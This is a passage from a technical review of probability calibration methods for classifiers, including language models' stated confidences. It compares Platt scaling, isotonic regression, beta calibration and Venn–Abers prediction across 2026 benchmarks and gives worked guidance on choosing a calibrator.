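Shen fitted three calibrators to 200 questions per test. Mean ECE over the 22 model-test pairs was 0.34 for the stated confidence, 0.12 after temperature scaling, 0.055 after Platt scaling on log-odds and 0.051 after isotonic regression. Isotonic regression had lower ECE than Platt scaling on 12 pairs and higher ECE on 7.

Temperature scaling fails here because it divides the log-odds of the confidence by a positive number, so a confidence above 50% stays above 50%. If a model's stated confidence is always above 50% but it is right only 22% of the time, temperature scaling cannot bring its ECE below 0.28. Platt scaling avoids this limit because its intercept β can shift all the outputs down. Temperature scaling ended at the limit on eight of the 22 pairs. It was often adequate on the others, and on six pairs it had a lower ECE than Platt scaling, although Shen writes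 that the other two methods beat it throughout.

The low ECE of Platt scaling and isotonic regression is not a strong result, because most of these confidences contain little information. The AUC for telling right answers from wrong ones was between 0.47 and 0.66, where 0.5 is chance. Replacing every confidence with the model's overall accuracy would also have given a low ECE. Isotonic regression sometimes did this, as it reduced the 20 confidence levels to about 5 on average and to one in the worst cases. Platt scaling kept all 20. Shen used Platt scaling to decide which questions a model should pass to a person, because setting a threshold requires several levels.

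### Clumped scores from a model that picks among options

Khan and Misri (2026), in *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon*, compared four methods on Laya, a smaller kind of language model that reads a text and gives a probability to each option its caller supplies. They used 1,065 synthetic items that another language model had written and labelled. The score was the probability Laya gave to its top option.

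Laya was overconfident on questions with 12 options, where its median confidence was 99.9% and its accuracy 72%. It was underconfident on questions with three to five options, where its mean confidence was 63% and its accuracy 69%. These errors partly cancelled in the pooled questions, so the ECE was 0.073 overall but 0.143 when Khan and Misri averaged it over four groups of questions. Using one temperature for all the questions raised the overall ECE to 0.173, because the questions with 12 options needed much flatter probabilities and those with three to five needed slightly sharper ones.

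They then fitted each method separately to each group. The table gives the average ECE over the groups on held-out items, from ten random splits, and the number of labels per group each method needed to bring it below about 0.09. The log loss comes from a single split.

| Method | Average ECE | Labels needed per group | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.143 | – | 0.69 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.078 | 10 | 0.51 |
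| Platt scaling on log-odds | 0.046 | 20 | 0.53 |
| Histogram binning | 0.076 | 40 | 0.52 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.074 | 80 | 0.57 |

The label counts rise with the flexibility of the method, as they did in Shaker and Hüllermeier's forests. The counts are rough because the two smallest groups had only about 71 and 20 items to fit, so "80 labels per group" applies only to the two larger groups. Isotonic regression had an ECE of 0 on the items it was fitted to, but 0.108 on new items in the same split.

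Temperature scaling had an advantage over the other methods here because it adjusts the probabilities of all the options, so two answers with the same top probability can get different calibrated values. On the 12-option questions, its calibrated probabilities for the middle 80% of answers ranged from 0.41 to 0.93. Isotonic regression and histogram binning used only the top probabilities, which were clustered near 1, and gave the most confident answers about 0.89. This may explain why temperature scaling had the lowest log loss even though Platt scaling had the lowest ECE.

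When nearly all the confidences in a group were close to 1, fitting Platt scaling with a plain version of Newton's method gave a slope of almost 80,000 and an average ECE of 0.139 on one split, instead of 0.078. Khan and Misri fixed this by limiting the step size. Lin, Lin and Weng's version of Platt's procedure has a similar safeguard.

Random splits probably make all these results look too good. When Khan and Misri held out one of their seven sets of items at a time, the average ECE after temperature scaling was 0.099 instead of 0.073, and calibration made the ECE worse on two of the sets.

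Other comparisons from 2026 rank the methods differently. *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (2026) tested Platt scaling and isotonic regression on language models' answers to mathematics questions and found that isotonic regression often reduced ECE the most. *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (2026) used larger calibration sets and found that Platt scaling, histogram binning and isotonic regression differed by only 0.01 to 0.03 in ECE, while temperature scaling was generally ineffective.

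*Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) calibrated three signals: the wording of an answer, the probabilities of its words and a measure of semantic uncertainty. It scored each on ECE and faithfulness divergence. Platt scaling had the lowest error in five of the six comparisons, and temperature scaling was the worst overall. On word probabilities, isotonic regression and histogram binning both had an ECE of 0.090, but their divergences were 1.65 and 0.51, respectively. The isotonic divergence had a standard deviation of 1.50, which the paper attributes to small calibration sets.

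## Two large benchmarks from 2026 and why they differ

Two benchmarks from 2026 each tested calibrators on hundreds of combinations of classifier and data set, but their recommendations only partly agree. In January, Manokhin and Grønhaug recommended beta calibration and Venn–Abers prediction as starting points and found that Platt scaling lowered log loss in only half of their runs. In May, Berta and colleagues published CalArena, where Platt scaling on log-odds was among the best three of 19 calibrators and Venn–Abers prediction barely improved on the original scores for tabular data. Much of the disagreement comes from how the two groups set up and scored their tests.

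### Twenty-one classifiers without tuning

Both benchmarks use data sets from TabArena. Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) built this collection by reviewing 1,053 data sets from earlier benchmarks and keeping 51. Each of the 51 had to come from a real prediction task, suit a random split into training and test cases, and have between 500 and 250,000 training cases.

Manokhin and Grønhaug used the 30 data sets with two classes. Their 21 classifiers include naive Bayes, support vector machines, nearest neighbours, several kinds of boosted trees, and neural networks. Two of them, TabICL and TabPFN, are tabular foundation models, which are pretrained networks that take a new training set as input instead of being trained on it. One classifier serves as a baseline and always outputs the base rate.

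They split each data set into five parts and tested on each part in turn. The calibration set came from the other four parts, so a calibrated classifier had fewer training cases than an uncalibrated one. With 21 classifiers, 30 data sets and five test parts, each calibrator had 3,150 runs. The table leaves out their fifth method, Pearsonify, which builds intervals around the probabilities and made log loss much worse.

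| Calibrator | Mean change in log loss | Runs with lower log loss | Mean change in Brier score | Runs with lower Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Venn–Abers prediction | −14.2% | 63.2% | −4.1% | 54.2% |
| Beta calibration | −13.7% | 67.1% | −3.9% | 57.5% |
| Platt scaling | −9.8% | 49.8% | A smaller fall than isotonic regression | Below 52.5% |
| Isotonic regression | Slight increase | – | −3.7% | 52.5% |

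Each change is a percentage of that run's uncalibrated loss, and the mean gives every run equal weight. A few very bad classifiers can therefore dominate the mean. Suppose calibration cuts one classifier's log loss from 2.0 to 0.4 and raises that of four others from 0.30 to 0.31. The mean change is −13%, although calibration helped only one of the five.

Something similar probably happened here. Naive Bayes, nearest neighbours and the plain neural network tended to have a higher log loss than the baseline that ignores the features, so almost any calibrator could improve them a lot. Platt scaling reduced log loss by 9.8% on average but helped in only half of cases, so its gains were much larger than its losses.

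Large increases can also skew the average percentage change, because a loss can fall by at most 100% but can rise without limit. Isotonic regression's slight average increase in log loss may therefore come from a few runs in which it gave a probability of 0 or 1 and was wrong. Its Brier score fell by nearly as much as beta calibration's, which supports this explanation.

### Strong classifiers that calibration made worse

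Before calibration, TabICL had the best average rank on log loss, 2.5 out of 21. CatBoost, a boosted-tree method, came second at 3.8, closely followed by TabPFN and the explainable boosting machine, which adds up small tree-based functions of the features. The uncalibrated versions of TabICL, CatBoost and the explainable boosting machine ranked ahead of their calibrated versions. TabPFN did better with beta calibration than without it. Calibration generally helped linear discriminant analysis, a classical method that assumes normally distributed features.

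Manokhin and Grønhaug note that they cannot separate the effect of the calibrator from the effect of the smaller training set. A rising Platt or beta curve cannot change the AUC, yet the AUC fell more often than it rose with every calibrator. This suggests that the classifiers separated the classes slightly less well after losing training cases. The average changes were all below 1%, but a model whose probabilities are already good also has little to gain from calibration.

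### How CalArena works

Berta and colleagues did not train any classifiers for CalArena. They gathered predictions that other researchers had stored, fitted the calibrators to the validation predictions and scored them on the test predictions. The binary part has three sets of experiments, each experiment being one classifier on one data set:

- 832 experiments with classical tabular models, from eight models on 104 data sets. The models are logistic regression, two kinds of random forest, three kinds of boosted trees and two neural networks.
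- 314 experiments with advanced tabular models, from 11 models on the same 30 TabArena data sets that Manokhin and Grønhaug used. Eight of the models are foundation models. Some combinations had no stored predictions.
- 13 experiments with image classifiers. Eight use medical images (breast ultrasound and pneumonia), and five use CIFAR-10, with its ten classes merged into animals and machines.

They compared 20 methods, counting no calibration as one. Their main measure is the win rate, which is the fraction of the other 19 methods that have a higher Brier score than the given method on an experiment. A method with a lower Brier score than 12 of them has a win rate of 12/19, or 0.63. They averaged the win rates over all experiments in a set.

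On the classical models, the best methods won only about 60% of their comparisons, while the uncalibrated scores won about 50%. Spline calibration, quadratic scaling and beta calibration did slightly better than the other methods. Spline calibration fits a smooth curve with no fixed formula and penalises sharp bends. Platt scaling on probabilities and the binning methods had lower win rates than no calibration.

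The differences were clearer on the advanced models, where the same three methods won more than 70% of their comparisons and the uncalibrated scores won fewer than half. On the images, Platt scaling on log-odds won more than 80% and the uncalibrated scores won fewer than 20%.

Averaged over the three sets of experiments, the top three methods were quadratic scaling, Platt scaling on log-odds and beta calibration, and spline calibration was fourth. This average gives the 13 image experiments as much weight as the 832 classical ones. That favours Platt scaling on log-odds, which came first on the images but was not in the top three on the classical models. The ranking on images is also the least certain, because the 13 experiments use only three data sets. The published confidence intervals were calculated as if the experiments were independent, so they are probably too narrow.

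The next table gives the average fall in loss for each set, in thousandths. A negative number means that the loss rose.

| Calibrator | Brier score, classical | Brier score, advanced | Brier score, images | Log loss, classical | Log loss, advanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic scaling | 3.6 | 2.5 | 32 | 13 | 14 |
| Platt scaling on log-odds | 3.0 | 2.5 | 34 | 11 | 14 |
| Beta calibration | 3.4 | 2.5 | 32 | 12 | 14 |
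| Spline calibration | 3.5 | 2.2 | 29 | 9 | 14 |
| Centred isotonic regression | 3.0 | 2.1 | 26 | −162 | −30 |
| Venn–Abers prediction | 2.8 | 1.6 | 35 | 16 | 13 |
| Isotonic regression | 2.3 | 1.5 | 30 | −162 | −29 |
| Platt scaling on probabilities | 1.6 | 0.5 | 11 | 10 | 7 |
| Equal-width bins | 0.8 | −0.2 | 4 | −104 | 3 |
| Equal-mass bins | −4.4 | −3.0 | 26 | −125 | −30 |

Average scores and win rates give different rankings here as well. On the classical models, equal-width bins and Platt scaling on probabilities lowered the average Brier score but had lower win rates than no calibration. They must have helped a lot in some experiments and done slight harm in many others.

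Centred isotonic regression improved the Brier score more on average than the standard form on both tabular sets, but the standard form did better on the images. Berta and colleagues attribute the tabular result to smoothness, since the centred form's sloping lines keep apart cases that flat steps would merge. Centring does not help with log loss, because the curve can still output exactly 0 or 1 at its ends.

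The spline calibration results show that a smooth calibrator does not need a simple formula. Berta and colleagues also tried boosted trees as calibrators, with the score as the only feature, and these generally did worse than the dedicated methods. On the classical set, CatBoost improved when it was limited to shallow trees or when its output was forced to rise with the score, and it did best with both constraints.

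### Platt scaling and its input

The two benchmarks seem to disagree most about Platt scaling, but they probably tested different versions of it. Manokhin and Grønhaug define a calibrator as a function from probabilities to probabilities, and their Platt formula takes the uncalibrated score directly. This suggests they fitted the logistic curve to probabilities, as scikit-learn does, rather than to log-odds.

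CalArena tests Platt scaling on both probabilities and log-odds. The probability version achieved about half the Brier improvement of the log-odds version on the classical models and about a fifth on the advanced models. On the classical models, the probability version also had a lower win rate than no calibration, which agrees with its success rate of one half in the January benchmark.

The image experiments suggest why the average log loss could still fall by 9.8%. In those experiments, Platt scaling on probabilities lowered log loss by 1.10, slightly more than Platt scaling on log-odds (1.02), but it lowered the Brier score by only a third as much as the log-odds version did. With probabilities as input, the fitted curve usually cannot get very close to 0 or 1. This removes the huge log loss penalties for confident mistakes, even when the curve fits the rest of the scale badly.

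### Venn–Abers prediction and the choice of measure

In CalArena, the ranking of Venn–Abers prediction depends on the loss. On the classical models, it lowered average log loss by 0.016, compared with 0.012 for beta calibration and 0.011 for Platt scaling on log-odds. On the Brier score, which CalArena uses for its main ranking, it came behind both. Log loss gives much more weight than the Brier score to probabilities near 0 and 1, and Venn–Abers prediction is designed to avoid such extreme probabilities. Manokhin and Grønhaug put log loss first in their results.

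The ranking of methods can also depend on whether a benchmark compares average improvement or how often each method helps. In the January benchmark, Venn–Abers prediction had the larger average improvement, but beta calibration helped more often on both measures. Manokhin and Grønhaug also report that Venn–Abers prediction had fewer extreme failures and slightly more extreme improvements. A win rate doesn't reflect these differences because it ignores the size of each improvement or failure.

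The mix of classifiers probably explains part of the remaining difference. Venn–Abers prediction can fit any increasing function, which helps when the original probabilities are badly distorted. It had the largest average Brier improvement on CalArena's image classifiers, whose original scores were poor. When a classifier is already close to calibrated, the same flexibility mostly adds noise. The January benchmark included untuned classifiers, some worse than the baseline. For its classical set, CalArena instead used the settings with the lowest validation log loss, which favours models that are already well calibrated.

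One small conflict remains, over whether Venn–Abers prediction or beta calibration does better. Venn–Abers prediction is ahead on the average Brier score in the January benchmark, by 4.1% to 3.9%, but beta calibration is ahead on both tabular sets in CalArena. Manokhin and Grønhaug ran no significance tests, and a gap of 0.2 percentage points may be chance.

### Where the calibration labels come from

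The January benchmark held out labelled cases for calibration, which left fewer for training the classifier. CalArena avoided this by using the predictions from eightfold cross-validation that come with TabArena's classifiers. Each classifier is trained eight times, each time on seven eighths of the training data, and each copy predicts the eighth it has not seen. Every training case therefore has a prediction from a model that did not train on it, so a calibrator can learn from all of them.

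For test cases, TabArena averages the predictions of the eight copies, which together have seen every training case (*Beyond IID*, 2026). Erickson and colleagues instead refit the foundation models on all the training data. Neither approach sets aside training cases solely for calibration. Scikit-learn's calibration class also uses cross-validation to score cases that the classifier has not seen.

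This difference could explain why calibration hurt strong models in one benchmark and helped them in the other. The 30 data sets are the same in both, and CalArena's 11 advanced models include two versions of TabICL. CalArena reports averages over all 11, so TabICL may still have gained nothing. Neither group compared the calibrated classifiers with uncalibrated ones trained on the same reduced data, which would test this explanation directly.

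CalArena's approach has two weaknesses. The calibrator learns from the predictions of single copies of a model, but for most models it is then applied to the average of eight copies. That average tends to be less extreme, so the calibrator corrects slightly different scores from those it learned from. The validation predictions were also used to choose each model's settings, and some models in TabArena used them to decide when to stop training. These predictions may therefore look a little better than predictions on new cases, which would make the fitted curve slightly too confident.

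The number of calibration labels does not explain why the two benchmarks differ on Venn–Abers prediction. CalArena's calibration sets were probably larger, since they did not have to be taken out of the training data. More labels should have helped Venn–Abers prediction more than beta calibration, but it did worse relative to beta calibration in CalArena than in the other benchmark.

### How large the gains are

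The best average improvement in Brier score was 0.0036 on CalArena's classical models and 0.0025 on the advanced ones. Removing an error of 6 percentage points from every prediction would lower the Brier score by 0.0036 (or an error of about 4 points, if the software sums the score over both classes). A correction of that size would be useful if it applied everywhere, but uncalibrated scores won about half of their comparisons on the classical models, so the average must combine large gains on some experiments with little or no gain on many others. The 95% confidence interval for the classical models' improvement is 0.0036 ± 0.0039, which includes zero.

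The choice among the leading methods hardly matters. Quadratic scaling, beta calibration and Platt scaling on log-odds differ by at most 0.0006 on the classical models and by less than 0.0001 on the advanced ones. Applying Platt scaling to log-odds instead of probabilities gains 0.0014 on the classical models and 0.0020 on the advanced ones. The state of the original classifier matters more than either choice, since the gains were about ten times as large on images as on tabular data.

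The January benchmark's Brier gains are similar in size. Random forests in Shaker and Hüllermeier's experiments had Brier scores of about 0.09, so a 4% reduction would be 0.0036. The January gains in log loss look larger. The same forests had a log loss of about 0.3, so a 14% reduction would be 0.04, two to three times the best average gain on CalArena's tabular sets. One would expect this if the January average includes several untuned classifiers that make confident mistakes.

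Calibration barely changes class assignments at a threshold of 0.5. The largest average gain in accuracy was 0.008% in the January benchmark and about 0.1 percentage points on CalArena's tabular sets. Equal-mass bins lowered accuracy by 0.6 points on the classical models.

### Conditions that neither benchmark tests

Neither benchmark includes language models, whose stated confidences often clump at a few round numbers. Berta and colleagues list them as future work. Most of CalArena's tabular models give finely graded probabilities, so its results for smooth curves may not apply to a model that uses only 20 confidence levels. CalArena also gives every calibrator probabilities as input, so it provides little evidence about unbounded scores such as the distances from a support vector machine.

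Neither group varied the number of calibration labels while keeping everything else fixed. Calibration set size differs between data sets, but so do the features, the base rate and the difficulty of the task. Anyone could run a controlled test with CalArena's published files by refitting the calibrators to random subsets of one experiment's calibration set and scoring them on the same test cases.

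The true calibration map is unknown in every experiment, so one cannot tell from a high loss whether a calibrator had the wrong shape or too few labels. Manokhin and Grønhaug discuss how to generate artificial data with known probabilities but leave such tests to a later study.

Both benchmarks used random splits, so neither tested a calibrator on a population that had changed since the calibration labels were collected. TabArena leaves out data sets with fewer than 500 training cases, where simple calibrators should have their clearest advantage. CalArena's classical set has no such minimum, but its quality is less certain. It comes from the TabRepo archive, and only 19 of the 200 data sets there passed the checks of Erickson and colleagues. At least 85 of the 104 data sets used in CalArena's largest group of experiments therefore did not pass, for reasons that could include duplication,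 small size, leaked answers or the lack of a real prediction task.

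## Choosing and checking a calibrator for a given set of scores

On CalArena's classical tabular models, uncalibrated scores won about half of their comparisons, so the first decision is whether to calibrate. Scores that are not probabilities, such as a support vector machine's distances, need a calibrator if the user wants probabilities. For scores between 0 and 1, a statistical test can help with the decision.

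### Testing whether the scores need calibration

Kull and colleagues built their test on beta calibration, whose formula includes the identity map. If the scores are already calibrated, the fitted curve should lie close to the diagonal. The test statistic is the area between the two:

A = ∫₀¹ |fitted curve(s) − s| ds.

Even a calibrated classifier gives an area greater than 0, because the labels are random. To measure this effect, Kull and colleagues took n evenly spaced scores between 0 and 1, drew each label with the score as its probability, fitted a beta curve and measured the area. Over many repetitions, the areas closely followed a gamma distribution with shape 4.84 and scale 1/√(91n). Its mean is about 0.51/√n, and 5% of the areas exceed about 0.94/√n. The p-value is the share of this distribution above the observed area.

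Suppose a fit to 1,000 labels gives a = b = 0.8 and c = 0, so the curve maps a score of 0.9 to 0.85. The area between the curve and the diagonal is about 0.032 and the p-value is about 0.03, so the scores are probably miscalibrated. With 250 labels, the same curve would have a p-value above 0.4.

Kull and colleagues ran the test on their support vector machines, logistic regressions, naive Bayes classifiers and neural networks. When the p-value was above 0.135, in only slightly more than half of cases did beta calibration lower the log loss. This proportion rose steadily as the p-value fell.

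The test can miss miscalibration, as Kull and colleagues mention in a footnote, because the true map can be far from the diagonal while the best beta curve is close to it. For example, suppose the scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the true probability is 10 points above the score between 0.5 and 0.7 and 3 points below it between 0.7 and 0.9, with mirror-image errors below 0.5. The scores are off by about 5 points on average, but the errors cancel in the equations that determine a, b and c. The best beta curve is therefore almost exactly the diagonal, and the test would miss the problem however many labels it used.

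The gamma distribution also assumes evenly spread scores. If most scores lie near 0, few cases determine the curve's upper end, so the area can be large by chance and the test can raise false alarms. The user can avoid this by repeating the simulation with the real scores instead of evenly spaced ones.

A more general check doesn't require a formula for the calibration map. *Rethinking Early Stopping* (2025) cites a proof that a binary classifier is perfectly calibrated if no function of its scores can lower its proper loss. The user can therefore include "no calibration" as a candidate in the comparison below and keep the original scores if no calibrator clearly beats them.

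### Requirements that rule methods out

Some uses exclude a calibrator however accurate it is.

| Requirement | Methods that fail | Alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| Keep every case in order, for example to pick the 100 riskiest | Histogram binning, isotonic regression, Venn–Abers prediction | Platt scaling or beta calibration |
| No outputs of 0 or 1 | Isotonic regression, unsmoothed bins | Platt scaling, beta calibration, Venn–Abers prediction |
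| A guarantee that needs no assumption about the map's shape | Platt scaling, beta calibration | Equal-mass binning; Venn–Abers prediction for its pair of probabilities |
| Estimates that almost never err on the costly side | All five methods | Confidence bounds, described below |

The first requirement is often easy to work around by taking the probability from isotonic regression and ordering the cases within each step by their original scores.

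### A changed base rate

If the share of positives changes from π to π′ and the two class score distributions stay the same, the user can keep the calibrator and correct its output p:

new odds = p/(1−p) × [π′/(1−π′)] / [π/(1−π)].

For example, when the base rate falls from 10% to 2%, a probability of 30% becomes 7.3%. Kull and colleagues mention moving the decision threshold as an equivalent correction. Here, acting at a corrected probability of 50% means acting at an old probability of about 84%.

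The correction for a changed base rate works with any calibrator, but it cannot change an output of 0 or 1, because it multiplies the odds, which are 0 or infinite at those values. Plain isotonic regression can produce such outputs, which is another reason to avoid it when the base rate is expected to change.

The assumption about the score distributions can fail. A flu season changes how many patients are ill, and the formula can handle that if ill patients still get the same distribution of scores. A new disease with similar symptoms changes the scores of the negatives, so the user needs new labels. Kull and colleagues suggest running the beta test on recent cases to check whether the calibrator needs refitting.

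### When overestimates cost more than underestimates

An ordinary calibrator is meant to be right on average, so it overestimates about half the time. *Cautious Calibration in Binary Classification* (Allikivi, Järve and Kull, 2024) describes a self-driving car that sets its speed by the estimated probability that the road is clear. A higher speed saves a little time if the road is clear but does far more harm if it is not.

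In one model, a decision-maker chooses a risk level ξ, gaining ξ if the case is positive and losing ξ^l if it is negative. With l = 2 and a true probability c of a positive case, the best choice is ξ = c/(2(1−c)). At c = 0.98, this gives an expected gain of 12.0. Estimating the probability as 0.97 leads to a lower risk level and reduces the expected gain to 10.6. Estimating it as 0.99 roughly doubles the risk level and leads to an expected loss of 0.5.

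Their remedy is to report a lower bound for the probability at each score:

1. Take the calibration case at that score and the cases ranked just below it, 2,000 in all in their experiments.
2. Count the positives among them.
3. Compute the 99% lower confidence bound for a proportion with that count.

If 999 of 1,000 such cases are positive, the bound is about 0.993. The bound is safe because the true probability rises with the score, so the cases below have true probabilities no higher than the probability at the score itself. The same bound would not be safe for a whole bin, because cases at the bottom of the bin have lower probabilities than those at the top.

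Allikivi and colleagues tested this on 100 simulated maps, with true probabilities between 90% and 100%, and drew 500 calibration sets of about 10,000 cases for each. The table shows how often an estimate at a random position was above the true probability.

| Method | Overestimates |
|---|---|
| Isotonic regression | 55% |
| Beta calibration | 51% |
| Platt scaling | 50% |
| Venn–Abers prediction, lower probability p₀ | 40% |
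| One lower bound per isotonic block | 2.0% |
| Lower bound from the cases at and below the score | 0.2% |

The Venn–Abers lower probability is a poor safeguard with this many labels, because adding one negative hardly changes the fit. With one bound per isotonic block, the worst expected outcomes were worse than with Platt scaling, probably because the overestimates, though rare, were large.

Cautious estimates need many labels. Even if all 150 cases in a sample are positive, the 99% lower bound is only 0.97. The estimates are also deliberately too low, so a proper scoring rule will penalise them. A user who also needs ordinary probabilities should keep both versions. Where underestimates are the harmful error, the same reasoning gives an upper bound from the cases at and above the score.

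### Selecting by cross-validation

The user can choose among the remaining methods by cross-validation. The user divides the calibration set into five or ten parts, fits each method on all parts but one, and computes a proper score on the part left out. After repeating this for every part, the user averages each method's scores, uses the averages to pick a method, and refits it on the whole calibration set. Scoring the methods on the cases they were fitted to would favour isotonic regression.

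*Calibeating Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) shows the effect of reusing labels in a related task, estimating a population average from a few labels and many model scores. With 20 labels, confidence intervals based on isotonic calibration contained the true average in 81% to 87% of simulations. Fitting the calibrator without the case being corrected raised this to between 90% and 93%.

With few labels, cross-validation often picks the wrong method. If one calibrator is exactly right and another is off by d on a typical case, the expected gap in Brier score is d². The gap measured on n cases has a standard error of about 2d·√(v/n), where v is the average of c*(1−c*), or 1/6 in the uniform example. The expected gap therefore reaches twice its standard error only at about n = 2.7/d², or roughly 1,100 labels for d = 0.05 and 6,700 for d = 0.02.

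The next table gives the chance that the better calibrator gets the lower Brier score. The real chance is lower, because refitting the calibrators on each part adds noise.

| Labels | Off by 2 points | Off by 5 points | Off by 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 62% | 77% | 93% |
| 2,000 | 86% | Over 99% | Over 99% |
| 20,000 | Over 99% | Over 99% | Over 99% |

Picking the worse of two similar calibrators does little harm, since it adds only d² to the loss. The more serious mistake is picking a flexible method that did well by luck on a small set. A sensible rule is to start with the simplest candidate and switch only if a more flexible one beats it by more than one standard error, estimated from the case-by-case differences in loss.

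Accuracy is a poor criterion for this choice, because a calibrator can improve every probability without moving any case across 50%. The scikit-learn developers are correcting a similar default in a class that tunes logistic regression, which will select by log loss instead of accuracy from version 1.11 (*Version 1.9*, 2026).

When the user picks the calibrator with the lowest cross-validated loss, that loss slightly underestimates the calibrator's loss on new cases. An unbiased estimate needs test cases that were not used in the choice. Cases from the same patient or the same day belong in the same part of the split, because otherwise the calibrator is fitted on near-copies of the cases used to score it.

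### Cross-fitting to save labels

When the user can retrain the classifier, cross-fitting lets every labelled case serve for both training and calibration. Like the cross-validation behind CalArena's predictions, it scores each case with a copy of the classifier that never saw it. The scikit-learn user guide describes two ways to use these scores. With 2,000 labelled cases and five parts, they work as follows:

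- **Averaging** keeps all five classifiers, each trained on 1,600 cases and paired with its own calibrator fitted on 400. The prediction is the average of the five calibrated outputs.
- **Pooling** fits one calibrator to all 2,000 scores and applies it to a classifier retrained on all 2,000 cases.

The guide recommends averaging for accuracy and pooling for speed, but the choice also depends on the calibrator. With averaging, each isotonic regression is fitted to only 400 labels, though averaging the five step functions smooths out some of the noise. Pooling fits one isotonic regression to all 2,000 labels, but the scores come from five different classifiers, and the final classifier, trained on more data, may have a slightly different map from scores to probabilities.

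A user who cannot retrain the classifier, for example because a company hosts it online, can fit the calibrator on all the labeled examples and use cross-validation only to choose the calibration method.

When positives are rare, each fold should have the same share of them as the whole set, because a calibrator can't learn from a fold that has none. Manokhin and Grønhaug also repeat a warning that random test sets are unsuitable for imbalanced data.

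### What scikit-learn does by default

By default, scikit-learn's *CalibratedClassifierCV* applies Platt scaling with five-fold cross-fitting and averaging. It also offers isotonic regression and temperature scaling, but beta calibration, Venn–Abers prediction and histogram binning need other code. Beta calibration takes a few lines with scikit-learn's logistic regression, but the user should switch off that class's default penalty on large coefficients.

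The input to Platt scaling depends on the software version. In July 2026, scikit-learn's *sklearn/calibration.py* used a classifier's unbounded decision score if it had one and the raw probability otherwise. Random forests and naive Bayes offer only probabilities, so the code fitted the curve to their raw probabilities, the version of Platt scaling that did worse in CalArena. The online documentation of the class describes a different rule, which uses the probability when available and converts it to log-odds first. The same line of code can therefore give different probabilities after an upgrade. A user whose version fits the curve to raw probabilities can convert them to log-odds and fit the logistic curve separately.

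The July code uses Platt's smoothed targets but fits isotonic regression to the plain labels. According to its comments, the outputs can be exactly zero. The code stops with an error if a class has fewer cases than there are folds.

The class documentation recommends against isotonic regression with far fewer than 1,000 calibration cases, and the user guide says it should match or beat Platt scaling above about 1,000. The crossover calculation and the later experiments do not support one fixed number, and the total number of cases is not very informative when positives are rare. The class documentation says Platt scaling may suit very imbalanced data because its intercept can shift all the probabilities, which temperature scaling cannot do. However, the user guide warns that the classes' scores may then have unequal variances, which Platt's formula does not fit. Both points are correct, and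 which matters more depends on the scores.

To check calibration, scikit-learn can plot the observed share of positives against the predicted probability in bins. By default it uses five bins of equal width. A new option sets the number of bins to the cube root of the number of cases, rounded up, which gives 10 bins for 1,000 cases. Bins with equal numbers of cases work better for skewed scores.

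### Case 1: 150 labels and roughly normal scores

Suppose a support vector machine gives scores that look normal in each class, with 75 positives and 75 negatives. The scores are distances, so they need a calibrator to turn them into probabilities. Platt scaling on the raw score is exact if the two classes have the same variance, which the user can check by comparing their estimated standard deviations. Each estimate from 75 cases has an error of about 8%, so a ratio between about 0.8 and 1.25 is consistent with equal variances. If the ratio were 2, the formula would need a squared term.

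Cross-validation is little help here, because when two calibrators differ by 5 points, it would pick the better one at most 77% of the time. Theory is a better guide. With so few labels, histogram binning would beat Platt scaling only if the best logistic curve were off by at least about 8 points. Platt scaling with smoothed targets, fitted to all 150 cases, is therefore the better choice.

If the class means are two standard deviations apart, the fitted probabilities will typically be off by about 4 percentage points, and an output of 50% has a standard error of about 6 points. Refitting the curve to random resamples of the 150 cases would show this spread. Equal-mass binning with two bins could guarantee only that each output is within 16 points of the true share, with 90% confidence.

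### Case 2: 20,000 labels and a plateau-shaped map

In the earlier simplified plateau map, with three levels of 2%, 50% and 98% and evenly spread scores, the fitted beta curve is about 0.1 away from the diagonal on average. This is far above the 0.007 that would be significant with 20,000 labels, so the scores clearly need calibration, but the test does not show that beta calibration is the right method.

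Cross-validation settles that question. The best Platt curve typically misses the true map by about 12 percentage points, and isotonic regression would have a Brier score about 0.015 lower, a difference of nearly 20 standard errors. Histogram binning with 27 bins (the cube root of 20,000) would also do well, but unlike isotonic regression it doesn't locate the jumps from the data, so its squared error would rise by about 0.004 if both jumps fell mid-bin.

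The ties isotonic regression produces do no harm on this map, because cases on the same plateau have the same true probability. But if 2% of the highest-scoring cases are negative, an average of about 50 positives rank above the highest negative, and isotonic regression gives them all a probability of 1. Venn–Abers prediction produces almost the same steps without this false certainty, so it is the better choice if the user will compute odds or log loss.

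### Case 3: 2,000 labels, 1% positives and scores near zero

Only 20 of these 2,000 cases are positive. The standard error of a count of 20 is about 4.5, so even the base rate is uncertain by about 22%. The beta test's gamma distribution does not suit scores crowded near 0, but comparing the sum of the scores with the number of positives can still reveal a large error. If the scores add up to 45 and are calibrated, we would expect about 45 positives, give or take 7, so 20 is far too few.

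Isotonic regression is a bad choice here because only 20 of the 2,000 labels are positive. About one new positive in 21 would score below every positive in the calibration set and get a probability of 0. Histogram binning with ten equal-mass bins would have two positives per bin on average, but with a good classifier most of the 20 would be in the top bin, and several other bins would have none and predict 0. Beta calibration's third parameter, b, mainly shapes the curve near 1, where there are almost no cases to estimate it from.

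That leaves Platt scaling on log-odds, which has two parameters. If the training data contained only a known fraction of the negatives, the undersampling formula can correct the resulting shift in scores before any fitting. The user can then compare three candidates by cross-validated log loss: the corrected scores, a version that fits only the intercept, and full Platt scaling. Each of five folds holds four positives, so the user should repeat the cross-validation with several random splits and prefer the simpler version unless the difference in log loss is clear.

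More labels would help most where the positives are. The user could label all the high-scoring cases and a random tenth of the rest, then give each case from that tenth a weight of 10 when fitting, which scikit-learn's calibrators allow. For the lowest scores, an upper bound is more informative than a point estimate. If the 1,000 cases ranked just above a low score include no positives, the true probability at that score is below 0.3% with 95% confidence, provided the true probability never falls as the score rises.
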